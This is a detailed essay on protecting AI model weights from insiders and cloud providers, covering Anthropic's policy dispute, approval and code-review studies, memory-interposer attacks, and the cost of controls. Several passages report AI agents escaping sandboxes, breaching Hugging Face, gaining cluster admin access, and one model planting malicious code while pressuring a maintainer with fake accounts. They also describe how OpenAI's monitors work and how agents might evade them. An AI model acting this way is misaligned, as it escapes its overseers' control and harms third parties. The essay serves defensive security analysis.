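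In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, then in force, Anthropic promised to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal weights, and the attackers covered included corporate espionage teams. Habryka reasons that Claude's weights must be in many ordinary data centres, because Claude is sold in so many regions of Amazon's and Google's clouds. He argues that a senior executive at either company could give a team access to the machines, and that a competent team with unlimited physical access could extract the weights because data centres do not yet have the protections that Anthropic's own paper on confidential computing calls for. He concludes that Anthropic was probably breaking its policy.

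This mattered because the policy committed Anthropic to restricting deployment and further scaling if it could not show that it met the standard. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, likewise describe the old policy as committing the company to pause if it could not put the required protections in place.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. The policy required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard in a partner's environment. But Clinton would not discuss particular partners, so readers had only his statement to rely on. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the policy's May 2025 amendment, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern.

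Holden Karnofsky, another Anthropic employee, also said at first that the amendment put Habryka's scenario out of scope. He cited CISA's definition of an insider, which covers people outside a company's own workforce. This usage is common, and the definitions that Pistillo and colleagues summarise would also include a cloud technician with authorised access. Habryka objected that a reader of the policy would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's employees or, at most, its contractors. He estimated that the exemption would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people on the broad reading, whereas he and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to weights.

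By the end of the exchange there were three readings of the exemption, with different results for a technician at a cloud provider.

| Who counts as a sophisticated insider | Did Anthropic promise to withstand a cloud technician who can touch the machines? |
|---|---|
| Only Anthropic's own people with access to systems that process weights | Yes |
| Anyone, at any company, with access to those systems | No |
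| Anyone, at any company, with authorised access to the weights themselves | Yes, unless he has that authorisation |

Habryka held the narrowest reading, and Anthropic's early replies implied the broadest. Karnofsky then said he had been thinking of authorised access to the weights and did not know why the policy referred to systems instead. He believed Anthropic was highly protected against partners' employees who had physical access but no authorisation, though he said he did not know every detail of how Anthropic had vetted the partners' controls.

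Habryka seems right that the wording was poor, since two Anthropic employees could not say definitively what it meant. His supporting evidence is weaker. He had consulted perhaps 5 to 15 people and some chatbots, and was 75 per cent confident that a neutral judge would agree with him.

The technical question is more important and remains open. One commenter cited NCC Group's review of Amazon's Nitro servers, but that review excluded physical security, which is the part Habryka doubts. Habryka infers from Anthropic's paper that the company's providers lack the protections the paper describes, but he had no direct knowledge of the racks that hold Claude.

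In a Twitter exchange that Habryka reproduces, the entrepreneur Max Hodak said it was absurd to think Microsoft would authorise a team to steal a customer's weights, because the executives would risk prison and the company would suffer permanent damage. Habryka estimated a roughly 6 per cent chance that Amazon, Google or Microsoft would consider such an attempt worthwhile within a year. He compared it with Volkswagen's emissions fraud, in which a large company took an enormous legal risk for a smaller gain.

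He also offered a hypothetical calculation in which 30 per cent of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, stolen weights made that 10 percentage points more likely, and the chance of getting caught was 10 per cent. The expected gain would be 3 per cent of the company's value, so the theft would pay only if getting caught cost less than 30 per cent of that value. Even on these generous assumptions, the theft is not obviously worthwhile, and the calculation leaves out the prison time that executives would personally face. Still, Anthropic's policy promised protection against a class of attacker, whether or not that attacker had a good reason to try.

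Karnofsky said he would argue for clearer wording in the next version. In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced the whole approach. For future safety levels, it drops specific lists of controls as "overly rigid" and instead describes the argument a developer should make and the kinds of attacker it should address. Critics can ask directly whether that argument covers a cloud provider's technicians and executives, but they have fewer fixed promises to check the answer against.

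### Why renting may still be safer

There is a good case for Anthropic's choice, which Habryka himself did not call reckless. Google and Amazon have spent more than a decade removing their own staff's access to production machines. A young developer that built its own data centre would have to repeat that work while its engineers were busy keeping training runs running. Anthropic estimated in version 2.2 of its policy that its ASL-3 security standard would require 5 to 10 per cent of employees to work on security or related tasks. In a company of 1,000, that is 50 to 100 people to secure everything from laptops to firmware.

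A cloud technician is in some respects a less dangerous insider than a developer's own administrator. The technician usually does not know which of many thousands of machines hold the weights, and an attempt to access a customer's data in memory would stand out because the job never requires it. A developer that moved the cluster in-house would still need technicians, and there would probably be less separation between the people who repair machines and the people who know what is on them.

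The argument is strongest when the threat is a lone dishonest employee at the provider and weakest when it is the provider's management, which sets the rules and can change them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop their own AI models, so for some customers the provider is also a competitor. Providers also differ. Habryka suspected that Microsoft's data centres were less secure than Amazon's or Google's, though he was not confident. A developer deciding where to put its weights should therefore compare a particular provider's controls with those it could realistically run itself, since a provider's size is only a rough guide to how good its controls are.

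### Contracts, keys, attestation and customer approval

Contracts are the easiest remedy to apply, and for office software and data contractors they may be the main one available. A developer can require background checks, prompt notice of a breach, the right to audit, and the same terms for subcontractors. The contract can also state who patches each component and who confirms that a test environment is closed. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the officer responsible for the policy reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with it.

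A contract does not physically stop anyone, though, and compensation cannot undo the theft of a model. Small developers may also have to accept a large provider's standard terms.

Customer-held keys are a technical control that limits the provider's access to checkpoints. The developer encrypts the checkpoints with a key kept outside the provider's systems, and the provider has to request each decryption. The developer can refuse, or cut off access altogether if it loses trust in the provider. This protects disks and backups well, but not weights that are decrypted for training. It also adds a point of failure, since a run that restarts as often as the K2 Team's needs the key service to be available at each restart.

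Attestation can narrow the gap during training, but it makes the developer depend more on the chipmaker, whose security guarantees generally don't cover physical attacks. Much of the benefit is lost if the provider also runs the key server or signs the attestation, because it is then vouching for itself.

The remaining option is to extend multi-party authorisation to the customer. Microsoft offers this as Customer Lockbox and Google as Access Approval. In Microsoft's version, a support engineer who needs to see a customer's data first gets approval inside Microsoft. The request and the reason for it then go to an approver chosen by the customer. The request expires if the approver doesn't respond within four days. If the approver agrees, the engineer gets access for a limited time, eight hours by default, and the system logs the decision. An insider at the provider would therefore need to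 deceive or recruit someone at the customer's company.

The customer's approver may not know enough to judge the request. Similarly, ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems, supervised by American "digital escorts", many of whom lacked the skill to tell whether a command was harmful. Microsoft said soon afterwards that it had stopped using engineers in China for this work.

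Customer Lockbox also has exceptions for legal demands for data, emergencies such as a major outage, and cases where an engineer comes across a customer's data by accident while repairing the platform. A technician can physically open a server without submitting a request. The provider runs the software that enforces the customer's refusal, so the customer has to trust that nobody at the provider can switch it off.

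## Experiments on reviewers, approvals and protected hardware

A developer that rents its machines and must approve each of its provider's requests assumes that the approver will notice a bad request and that the hardware will protect the weights from a technician who opens a server without approval. Researchers have tested both assumptions, mostly in settings that have little to do with AI training.

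### Reviewers and planted flaws

Code review offers the most direct tests of whether a second person notices a problem. Researchers plant a flaw in some code, ask programmers to review it and count how many find it. In a trial published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known flaws. None found all seven, even though they had been asked to look for security problems, and the more experienced reviewers were not necessarily more accurate.

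*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) describes a later trial in which 146 people, 105 of them with at least three years of professional experience, reviewed a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' holidays. The researchers did not mention security at first. Some participants received code with a textbook flaw called SQL injection, which lets text typed by a user become part of a database command. The others received code that failed to reject negative numbers, which a user could exploit. Both flaws arise because the program trusts whatever the user enters, but 52 of 80 participants (65 per cent) found the SQL injection and only 14 of 66 (21 per cent) found the less familiar flaw.

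The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a security flaw and invited those who had missed it to look again. Another 13 people found the SQL injection and seven more found the missing check on negative numbers. Sixty people never found the flaw in the code they reviewed. A saboteur can choose which kind of flaw to plant, so the lower detection rate matters more for a training cluster.

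In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested whether better instructions would help reviewers find security flaws. The 150 participants reviewed code with two such flaws. It wrote sensitive information to a log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an algorithm that attackers can break quickly. Some participants received no special instructions. The rest were told to look for security problems, and some of these also received either a general checklist or a short one tailored to the code.

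| Flaw | No mention of security | Told to look for security problems | Also given a general checklist | Also given a tailored checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive information in a log | 1 of 33 (3%) | 19 of 41 (46%) | 16 of 35 (46%) | 19 of 41 (46%) |
| Weak password protection | 7 of 33 (21%) | 25 of 41 (61%) | 20 of 35 (57%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

The instruction made a large difference, and the checklists made no significant further difference. The only uninstructed participant who noticed the log worked at a bank that warned its staff about that problem. Three uninstructed participants said finding the weak password protection was not their responsibility, and one assumed there would be "some separate security assessment". Two-party control is vulnerable to this attitude because the author may rely on the reviewer to catch problems while the reviewer relies on someone else.

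Telling reviewers to look for sabotage takes almost no effort, so a developer should do it. But each participant reviewed only one change, and the effect may fade after hundreds of reviews. Two reviewers would still miss many flaws if neither had been told to look for sabotage. If each had a 21 per cent chance of finding a flaw and they worked independently, both would miss it 62 per cent of the time. Two instructed reviewers, each with a 61 per cent chance, would both miss it 15 per cent of the time. Real pairs would probably do worse, because a flaw that one engineer misses is often hard for another to spot.

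These participants were volunteers reviewing unfamiliar code, and the only payment was a five-dollar donation to charity. An engineer who knows the code and has to maintain it may be more careful. But the planted flaws resembled ordinary mistakes, and nobody had tried to hide them the way a skilled saboteur would.

A reviewer who finds a planted flaw may not realise that it was deliberate, so the saboteur can fix it and try again with another. If each flaw has a 21 per cent chance of being detected, a saboteur who makes five attempts is almost certain to get at least one through, although there is about a 69 per cent chance that reviewers will notice at least one. A company therefore needs to record who introduced each serious flaw, so that somebody can spot a pattern.

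The size of a change also seems to affect whether reviewers catch security defects. In Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system, researchers compared 516 reviews that caught a security defect with 374 that missed one. Reviewers were less likely to catch a defect when the change was spread over more directories, and more likely when the review took longer. This comparison cannot prove cause, but it supports promoting code to the main training run in small pieces.

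### The Minnesota patches

In 2020 two researchers at the University of Minnesota, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, tested reviewers who did not know they were in an experiment. They used false names to send the maintainers of the Linux kernel small patches that appeared to fix minor bugs but were meant to introduce more serious ones. They said they would warn the maintainers before anyone merged a bad patch. In their paper, they presented the work as evidence that an attacker could slip vulnerabilities into open-source software this way.

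Kernel developers who later traced the patches reached a less alarming conclusion. One of the four patches meant to be harmful was accidentally correct, and the maintainers accepted none of the other three, though not always because they had noticed the planted bug. Three patches are too few to estimate how often review works. The result is still a little more encouraging than the online trials, perhaps because kernel maintainers know their code well and have reason to distrust strangers, but an insider's colleagues have less reason to distrust him.

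The maintainers had not agreed to take part in the experiment, and many objected that it had wasted volunteers' time and abused the trust on which the project depends. The university's ethics board had decided that the study was not research on human subjects, which seems hard to defend because it measured how people respond to deception. In April 2021, after another member of the same group submitted poor patches, the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman banned contributions from the university. Kernel developers re-examined more than 400 earlier patches from its staff and students and found that most were sound. Wu and Lu apologised and withdrew their paper.

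An AI agent has since done something similar without any researcher planning it. AISI (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that during one of its cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real harm resulted. Human attackers had used the same tactic on the maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, before a backdoor was found in it in 2024. None of the code-review trials above included this kind of social pressure, so their results may overstate how well reviewers would resist a determined attacker.

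### Reviewers with AI assistance

AI assistance does not necessarily make a human reviewer better. Rosalia Tufano and colleagues gave 29 experts programs to review, sometimes with an AI-written review as a starting point. The experts accepted most of the problems the AI had identified and tended to concentrate on the code it flagged. They found more minor problems than they did alone, but the number of serious problems they found did not increase, and they saved no time. An insider who learned what kinds of problems the assistant tends to miss could introduce one of them, and the human reviewer would probably be looking elsewhere.

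Experiments on writing code suggest that people also trust bad advice from an AI. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) summarises several of them. In one, 76 participants used a version of ChatGPT that researchers had rigged to recommend MD5, the weak algorithm from the 2022 review trial. Warnings did not overcome their reliance on its advice. In another, with 47 developers, those using an AI assistant wrote less secure code on four of five tasks but rated their own solutions as more secure. A third found only marginal differences, so the effect depends on the task.

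False alarms cause a different problem, because a reviewer who has dismissed many poor alerts may well dismiss a good one. When 17 professional developers tried an AI tool on their own companies' code, only 18 per cent of its alerts were useful without significant problems, according to the same summary.

*GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (2025) tested an AI reviewer working alone on code with known vulnerabilities. The reviewer often missed serious flaws, including SQL injection, and commented mostly on minor matters such as style. Models have improved greatly since then, so this is weak evidence about what an AI reviewer can find now. People's tendency to look where an assistant points may last longer, because it doesn't depend on the assistant reviewing badly. A cautious developer could ask human reviewers to finish their own review before seeing the AI's comments.

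### Approving the same request every day

A person who approves access requests usually has much less to examine than a code reviewer, often just a name, a machine and a reason. The greater danger is that they start approving requests out of habit.

Studies of computer warnings show how quickly this can happen. In a three-week field experiment by Anthony Vance and colleagues, people installed apps on their phones and saw warnings about the permissions the apps requested. They heeded the warnings less over time, though the decline was much smaller among people whose warnings kept changing in appearance. In a separate experiment, brain scans and eye tracking over a working week showed that attention fell with repetition and partly recovered overnight.

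People ignore some kinds of warning more than others. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt studied more than 25 million warnings in two web browsers in 2013. Users of Google's Chrome clicked past about 70 per cent of warnings about websites' security certificates, but users of both browsers clicked past fewer than a quarter of malware and phishing warnings. Much of the difference is probably because certificate warnings often appear on harmless sites. If so, requiring approval for trivial actions will train people to approve dangerous ones.

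Like ordinary phone and browser users, trained professionals seem to learn to click past alerts that are usually irrelevant. A 2006 review of medical research found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts, though many of those overrides were medically justified.

Experiments on visual search may be the closest comparison, because they test whether people notice something that rarely appears. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to find a target, such as a tool, in cluttered images. People missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. A later study found a similar effect in newly trained American airport screeners.

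Malicious access requests are presumably far rarer than one in a hundred. A developer that handles 50 requests each working day gets about 12,500 a year, and in most years perhaps none is malicious. Its approvers could go their whole careers without seeing one. They have some advantages over a screener: they may know the requester, they can ask questions, and their names are recorded on the decision. It is unclear whether these advantages make up for the rarity of malicious requests.

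An approver may also give in to persistence. In September 2022 an attacker with an Uber contractor's password repeatedly tried to log in, and each attempt sent an approval request to the contractor's phone. The contractor refused at first but eventually accepted one. The contractor was confirming a login rather than approving a colleague's request, but both controls depend on the person continuing to refuse.

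General training is probably not enough to prevent careless approval. In an eight-month study of more than 19,500 employees at a Californian hospital system, trained staff were only 1.7 percentage points less likely than untrained staff to fall for simulated phishing emails. Airports use a more direct method, inserting images of fictional weapons among scans of real bags so that screeners regularly see something they should catch. An AI developer could similarly insert fictional bad requests among the real ones.

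### Physical attacks on protected processors

Confidential computing should make a careless approval less damaging, because someone with administrative control of a machine still wouldn't be able to read the weights. In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on it, all using an interposer, a small circuit board fitted between a server's processor and one of its memory modules.

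| Attack | Type of memory | Reported cost | What the interposer does | Guarantees that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (September) | DDR4 | Under $50 | Redirects data | Secrecy and integrity on Intel SGX, attestation on AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap (October) | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Listens only | Secrecy and attestation on Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail (October) | DDR5, used in newer servers | Under $1,000 | Listens only | Secrecy and attestation on Intel SGX and TDX, secrecy on AMD SEV-SNP |

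Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are protected areas in the companies' processors. The processor encrypts data before sending it to memory, but on these servers the same data stored at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. Someone who can see the encrypted traffic can therefore recognise repeated values and gradually work out a secret. The processor also does not check that the data it reads back is the latest version, so someone who can redirect traffic can feed it old data. An earlier version of SGX made this check, but only for a small area of memory. Manufacturers dropped it when they extended protection to a server's whole memory, because it would have been slow and expensive.

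Even an attacker rated as an amateur on RAND's scale could afford the equipment for any of the three attacks. The skill is much harder to acquire, although publication of the attacks makes this somewhat easier.

Losing attestation is worse than losing secrecy on one machine. An insider who stole a signing key from a genuine processor could forge the statements that the key server relies on, and so make a machine with no protection pass attestation. The insider would need physical access only once. TEE.fail showed that stolen Intel keys could also undermine confidential computing on NVIDIA's accelerators, which depends on the processor beside them. None of the three attacks read the accelerator's own memory, which is inside the same package as the chip and would be much harder to tap.

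Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks of this kind fall outside the protections they claim for these products, and AMD said it did not plan a fix for TEE.fail. NVIDIA said that physical controls in the data centre reduce the risk. AMD had, however, released a firmware update for BadRAM, a related attack from December 2024 that needed about $10 of equipment. The update checks the memory as the machine starts, and Battering RAM got around it by behaving normally until the check was over.

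The makers' position is consistent with what they had published, and it is reasonable for attackers who can't enter the building. But companies buy confidential computing largely so that they don't have to trust the people who run the building, including cloud technicians, whose job is to open servers. In a cluster where hardware fails daily, a technician could take a machine out of its rack and handle its memory without arousing suspicion, and one compromised machine may be enough to expose the whole model.

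The attacks also require administrative control of the machine's software, which many technicians do not have. If a provider keeps repair and administration separate, a technician must recruit an administrator or steal an administrator's credentials. This separation is in effect a form of two-party control, but it is lost if the provider lets on-site staff log in to the machines they repair.

Other, fairly ordinary precautions include having two people attend every repair, as the SL5 draft requires, and inspecting a machine before it rejoins the cluster. Apple's seals and tamper sensors address the same weakness. The key server can also refuse a processor that appears in an unexpected place, or in two places at once. Protected hardware is still worth having, mainly against people who have only remote access, but a developer using it also has to control who enters the room.

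### OpenAI's replay test

Developers also need to notice when other controls have failed. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes the monitoring OpenAI expanded after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI replayed the agents' recorded activity with the new monitors running. Business Today reports that, in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

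The monitoring works in stages that get more expensive as they go, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language report:

- Small classifiers look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI has set them to flag as many real cases as possible, at the price of false alarms.
- A reviewing model reads what was flagged, including the agent's reasoning and its use of tools. It also gets a random 5 per cent of the unflagged traffic, in case the classifiers miss unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.
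- An investigating agent reads the full history and can run code in isolation to work out what happened.
- For sensitive work, a further automated check compares the transcript with network logs before the system decides whether to alert a person.

It is good that OpenAI ran this test, and the result suggests that the new monitors can recognise what happened in July. But OpenAI built them after studying the incident, and The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported in August that the company was already aiming for an alert within 30 minutes. The monitors ought to catch the incident they were designed around, so the test is weaker evidence that they would catch a new kind of escape. OpenAI also ran the replay itself, and Diario TI notes that no independent validation has been published.

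The agents in a recording also cannot react to the monitors. Agents that knew about the monitors might have moved more slowly, split the work into innocent-looking pieces or tried to switch the monitors off. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that OpenAI has separately run simulated incidents in which advanced agents try to evade or disable the monitoring. Those tests address this weakness better than the replay does. A single replayed incident also cannot show how many false alarms the security team would receive in an ordinary week, which affects how seriously people take the alerts.

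People may also fail to act on an alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or did not act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. One was an alert from a security monitoring tool on 27 June, about two weeks before the breach. The 30 hours gained in the replay would have helped only if someone had stopped the agents in that time.

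A live incident in September provides better evidence on this point because it tested people as well as software. A model in training reached the internet through a misconfigured part of the network. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. This was only one case, and OpenAI's staff were probably unusually alert at the time.

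Even alerts this fast could come too late to stop a theft, because a thief could copy the K2 Team's largest model in about ten minutes at ten gigabits per second. Fast detection therefore protects weights only when an egress limit slows the copying.

The replay is weaker evidence about human insiders, because much of the monitoring examines an AI model's internal activity and written reasoning, neither of which is available for a human engineer. The network logs would still record the engineer's actions, but the replay did not test whether the system would detect theft by a human.

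### Outsiders inside the monitoring system

The July incident was partly a failure of monitoring coverage. OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour in the evaluation where the agents were running, and the agents later gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the safeguards used on its public products would have detected the incident. If so, OpenAI most urgently needed to find out where its monitors were missing.

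In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) tried to estimate how much of its agents' activity OpenAI monitored and to determine whether the agents could disable or subvert the monitoring. Rein works at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Kaufman at Redwood Research, which studies how to use untrusted models safely. Between 21 July and 11 August, they had access to OpenAI's code, internal documents and the monitors' instructions, and interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They found several previously unknown weaknesses and described their work in a 61-page report for OpenAI's staff.

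This kind of access is rare, and it makes the exercise more informative than an ordinary penetration test, in which outsiders may spend most of their time trying to get in. An insider starts with the access and knowledge that Rein and Kaufman were given. Their findings apply to the monitoring in place on or before 21 July, not to the expanded version used in the replay. According to Diario TI, OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, its flagship. A second exercise on the new system would show whether the company has fixed the weaknesses or only added monitors around them.

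The exercise also tested monitoring of AI agents, not approval by people. The Hacktron researchers who reached OpenAI's shared repository in July were testing its defences against outsiders. Neither group tried to find out whether an employee could persuade a colleague to approve access to the weights.

### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests multi-party authorisation on an AI training cluster. The evidence for it comes from related areas, such as code review, browser warnings and airport scans, and from calculations that use invented rates of corruption and carelessness. A developer could measure at least the rate of carelessness without much difficulty.

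An organisation could have a small team submit fake requests that approvers should reject, using the normal system. Some might cite a fault ticket for the wrong machine or ask for far more time than the repair needs. Others might come from a senior manager who wants an answer at once. The team would stop each request before it took effect and count how many the approvers accepted. It could then repeat the test with approvers chosen at random, or explicitly told to look for theft and sabotage, to see whether either change leads them to reject more of the requests.

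If approvers refused 50 out of 50 fictional requests, the true rate of careless approval could still plausibly be as high as 6 per cent. To show with similar confidence that the rate was below 1 per cent, the company would need about 300 refusals in a row. Even then, the result would apply only to tricks that the team had thought of.

The Minnesota dispute suggests how to run these tests without losing people's trust. The company can tell all approvers beforehand that some requests will be fictional, without saying which, and promise not to punish anyone for a single mistake. The warning would probably make approvers more careful, which makes the measurement slightly less accurate but is a benefit if the tests continue.

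Collusion would be much harder to test. A company can ask two employees to pretend to conspire and check whether it can detect them from the logs, but it cannot ethically offer real bribes to find out how many employees would accept. Experiments can therefore estimate how often an honest approver fails, but companies will probably still have to guess the chance that two people are corrupt at the same time.

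## What the controls cost

Controls that slow down a dishonest insider also slow down honest colleagues. No AI developer has published a full account of the controls' drawbacks. Researchers have measured quite carefully how much encryption slows computing, but for other drawbacks the best available figure is a guess or a remark in a talk.

### Building the systems

RAND estimates that reaching SL3, the first level meant to stop a lone insider, takes six to twelve months, but it doesn't attach a sum of money to that estimate. The best indication of the staff involved comes from Anthropic, which moved about 150 product engineers in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that they joined the security, reliability and privacy teams, so only some of them will have worked on insider controls. The move began in April, according to Fortune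 (2026), and eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* describes it as temporary. If each engineer costs $500,000 a year and the move lasted six months (both figures are invented), the bill for all 150 would be $37.5 million.

Anthropic also gave up some training time. It told Axios that it had paused work in some training environments to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. OpenAI reportedly reassigned a quarter of its production engineers, but the cost is hard to estimate without knowing how many it has, and the one-quarter figure comes from a single anonymous source.

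Running the controls also takes staff. Anthropic earlier estimated that its ASL-3 standard would occupy 5 to 10 per cent of employees, the only published figure of this kind among the leading developers' policies discussed here.

The only cost figure for SL5, the level meant to withstand a state's top-priority operations, is very rough. Sella Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* says full-scale SL5 facilities would take "tens of billions in funding". This is an informed opinion, since Nevo helped write RAND's 2024 report on model weights, but he gives no breakdown. Much of the money would presumably buy buildings and chips that a developer needs anyway. The extra cost of securing them could be far smaller, and nobody appears to have estimated it separately.

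### Waiting for approval

Developers have not published how long their approvals take, so this estimate uses a hypothetical company with 300 researchers and a cluster that costs $1 billion a year. Each researcher makes four privileged requests a week, and each request takes 10 minutes of the researcher's time and 3 minutes of the approver's. The 1,200 weekly requests take 260 hours in total, which is the work of 6.5 full-time staff. At $500,000 a year per person, that costs about $3.3 million a year. If another control slowed the cluster by 5 per cent, the company would lose $50 million a year, about 15 times as much.

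If each approval took an eight-hour working day, approvals would become more expensive than the slower cluster. A researcher who could do no other work in the meantime would spend 32 hours of a 40-hour week waiting. The company would lose 9,660 hours a week, equivalent to about 240 full-time staff. That would cost roughly $121 million a year, more than twice as much as the slower cluster.

The $121 million is an upper limit, because most researchers would find other work while they waited. The two costs are equal when a researcher loses about 3 hours and 17 minutes of work per request. A company whose approvers answer within minutes can therefore mostly ignore the cost of waiting, but one whose approvers answer the next morning probably can't.

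Answering requests quickly requires enough approvers, but a short list of approvers is more secure. If only five people could approve requests, each would handle 240 a week, or 48 a day. Reading them would take each approver only 12 hours a week, but the studies of repeated warnings suggest that few people would still be attentive by the fortieth request of the day. Building narrow tools for routine tasks reduces the number of requests, which saves time and helps approvers stay attentive.

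### Human review when agents write the code

Code review also takes a colleague's time, and AI is increasing the amount of code to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes merged per engineer. The company met the goal in the tenth month, by which time it was attributing about 90 per cent of changes to AI.

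Each reviewer handled about twice as many changes as before. Automated reviewers soon covered more of the changes than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. These results were measured at a single company that does not train frontier models. Developers also chose for themselves when to start using AI, so the exact size of its effect on output is uncertain.

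The company did not reverse or repair a larger share of its changes afterwards, which suggests that lighter review did little harm to ordinary code. But the steady rate is little evidence of whether reviewers would have caught a saboteur, who tries to write changes that nobody will want to reverse.

Human review seems to be declining in AI research too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged changes per quarter in open-source AI projects and found that human review generally fell as signs of automation increased. Among "fleet operators", who appear to be contributors running many agents, the share of changes formally reviewed by another person fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent. The review rate was typically lower for changes written with AI, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but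 weighting the results by contributor removed this gap, so a small number of very prolific people may account for it.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey with interviews, found no support for the idea that AI review eliminates the difficulty of reviewing large amounts of code. The interviews suggested that teams may turn to AI review because they are already overloaded.

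Agents would add to the cost of access requests in the same way. Suppose each researcher's agents at the invented company make 40 requests a week. At 3 minutes per request, human approvers would spend 600 hours a week reading them, which is 15 full-time jobs, even if no researcher had to wait.

### Lost computing speed

Of these controls, confidential computing has the best measurements. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same jobs with protection on and off, on one machine with eight NVIDIA B200 accelerators. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tests already trained models on a single accelerator of the previous generation. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same type of accelerator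 but repeatedly swaps models in and out of its memory. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers training, but the study was done before NVIDIA released the software for protecting several accelerators together, so it emulates the encryption with custom programs.

| Work | Hardware | Effect of protection | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
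| Training, standard 16-bit numbers | Eight B200s | 11 to 13% more time per step | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training, 8-bit numbers | Eight B200s | 24% more time per step | Asad and Grunseid |
| Running a large model, well configured | Four or eight B200s | 1.5 to 3% less output | Asad and Grunseid |
| Running a small model, standard software | One B200 | 34 to 39% less output | Asad and Grunseid |
| Running a model at a steady rate | One H100 | 15 to 17.5% less output | Wang and colleagues |
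| Running several models in turn | One H100 | 31 to 41% less output | Martínez Ibarra and colleagues |
| Training, emulated | Four accelerators | 8.68 times as long on average | Lee and colleagues |

The H100 figures are converted from those of Wang and colleagues, who report drops of 17.7 and 21.1 per cent. Their formula divides the difference in speed by the slower speed, so their percentages show how much faster the unprotected machine was. They advise reserving 15 to 25 per cent more capacity.

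The performance loss varies so much because encryption slows communication but hardly affects calculation. An accelerator running a finished model by itself communicates little, so most of its loss comes from software that makes it wait for the main processor, and better software removed nearly all of that loss. Swapping models is slow because each one has to pass through the encrypted link as it loads. In training, the accelerators constantly exchange results, and Asad and Grunseid regard the 10 to 13 per cent loss as a hardware limit that software cannot remove.

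Lee and colleagues show how much protecting this communication can slow training. In the common arrangement they studied, each of *n* accelerators has a full copy of the model, and all of them combine their corrections *k* times per step. Protecting these exchanges takes 4*k*(*n* − 1) operations per step. GPT-2-XL, an older language model, has 142 exchanges per step, so four accelerators needed 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704 operations, and each step took 41.6 times as long as without protection. Sending fewer, larger batches reduced this to about three times as long.

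The 2026 figures are much lower, probably in large part because the newer accelerators have built-in encryption for the links between them. These figures are also the better guide for a developer buying hardware now, but Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, a company in this business, and their tests assumed that the system was secure.

Asad and Grunseid tested one machine, while a frontier run uses hundreds or thousands. With protection on, their system could not use GPUDirect RDMA, a feature that lets a network card move data directly into and out of an accelerator's memory. Without it, data going to another machine has to pass through the main processors at both ends. They did not measure the effect of this detour. They expect a new standard for attaching devices securely to remove it eventually, but their system did not yet have the necessary hardware and driver support. The overhead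 of protecting a whole frontier training run is therefore unknown, and it could be well above 13 per cent.

Even a 13 per cent overhead would add $130 million a year to the cost of the same work on the invented company's cluster, or lengthen a 90-day training run to about 102 days. A developer that only wants to protect finished models would have a much smaller overhead, perhaps 1.5 to 3 per cent if its engineers configure the software well.

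### Repairs and avoided outages

A cluster that costs $1 billion a year costs about $114,000 an hour, even when it is idle awaiting repair. On such a cluster, adding a 10-minute approval to each of the 40 rollbacks in the K2 Team's largest run would have cost about $760,000. If each rollback had been delayed eight hours because the approver was asleep, the cost would have been $36.5 million. These figures are illustrative because no developer appears to have published how much approvals lengthen repairs.

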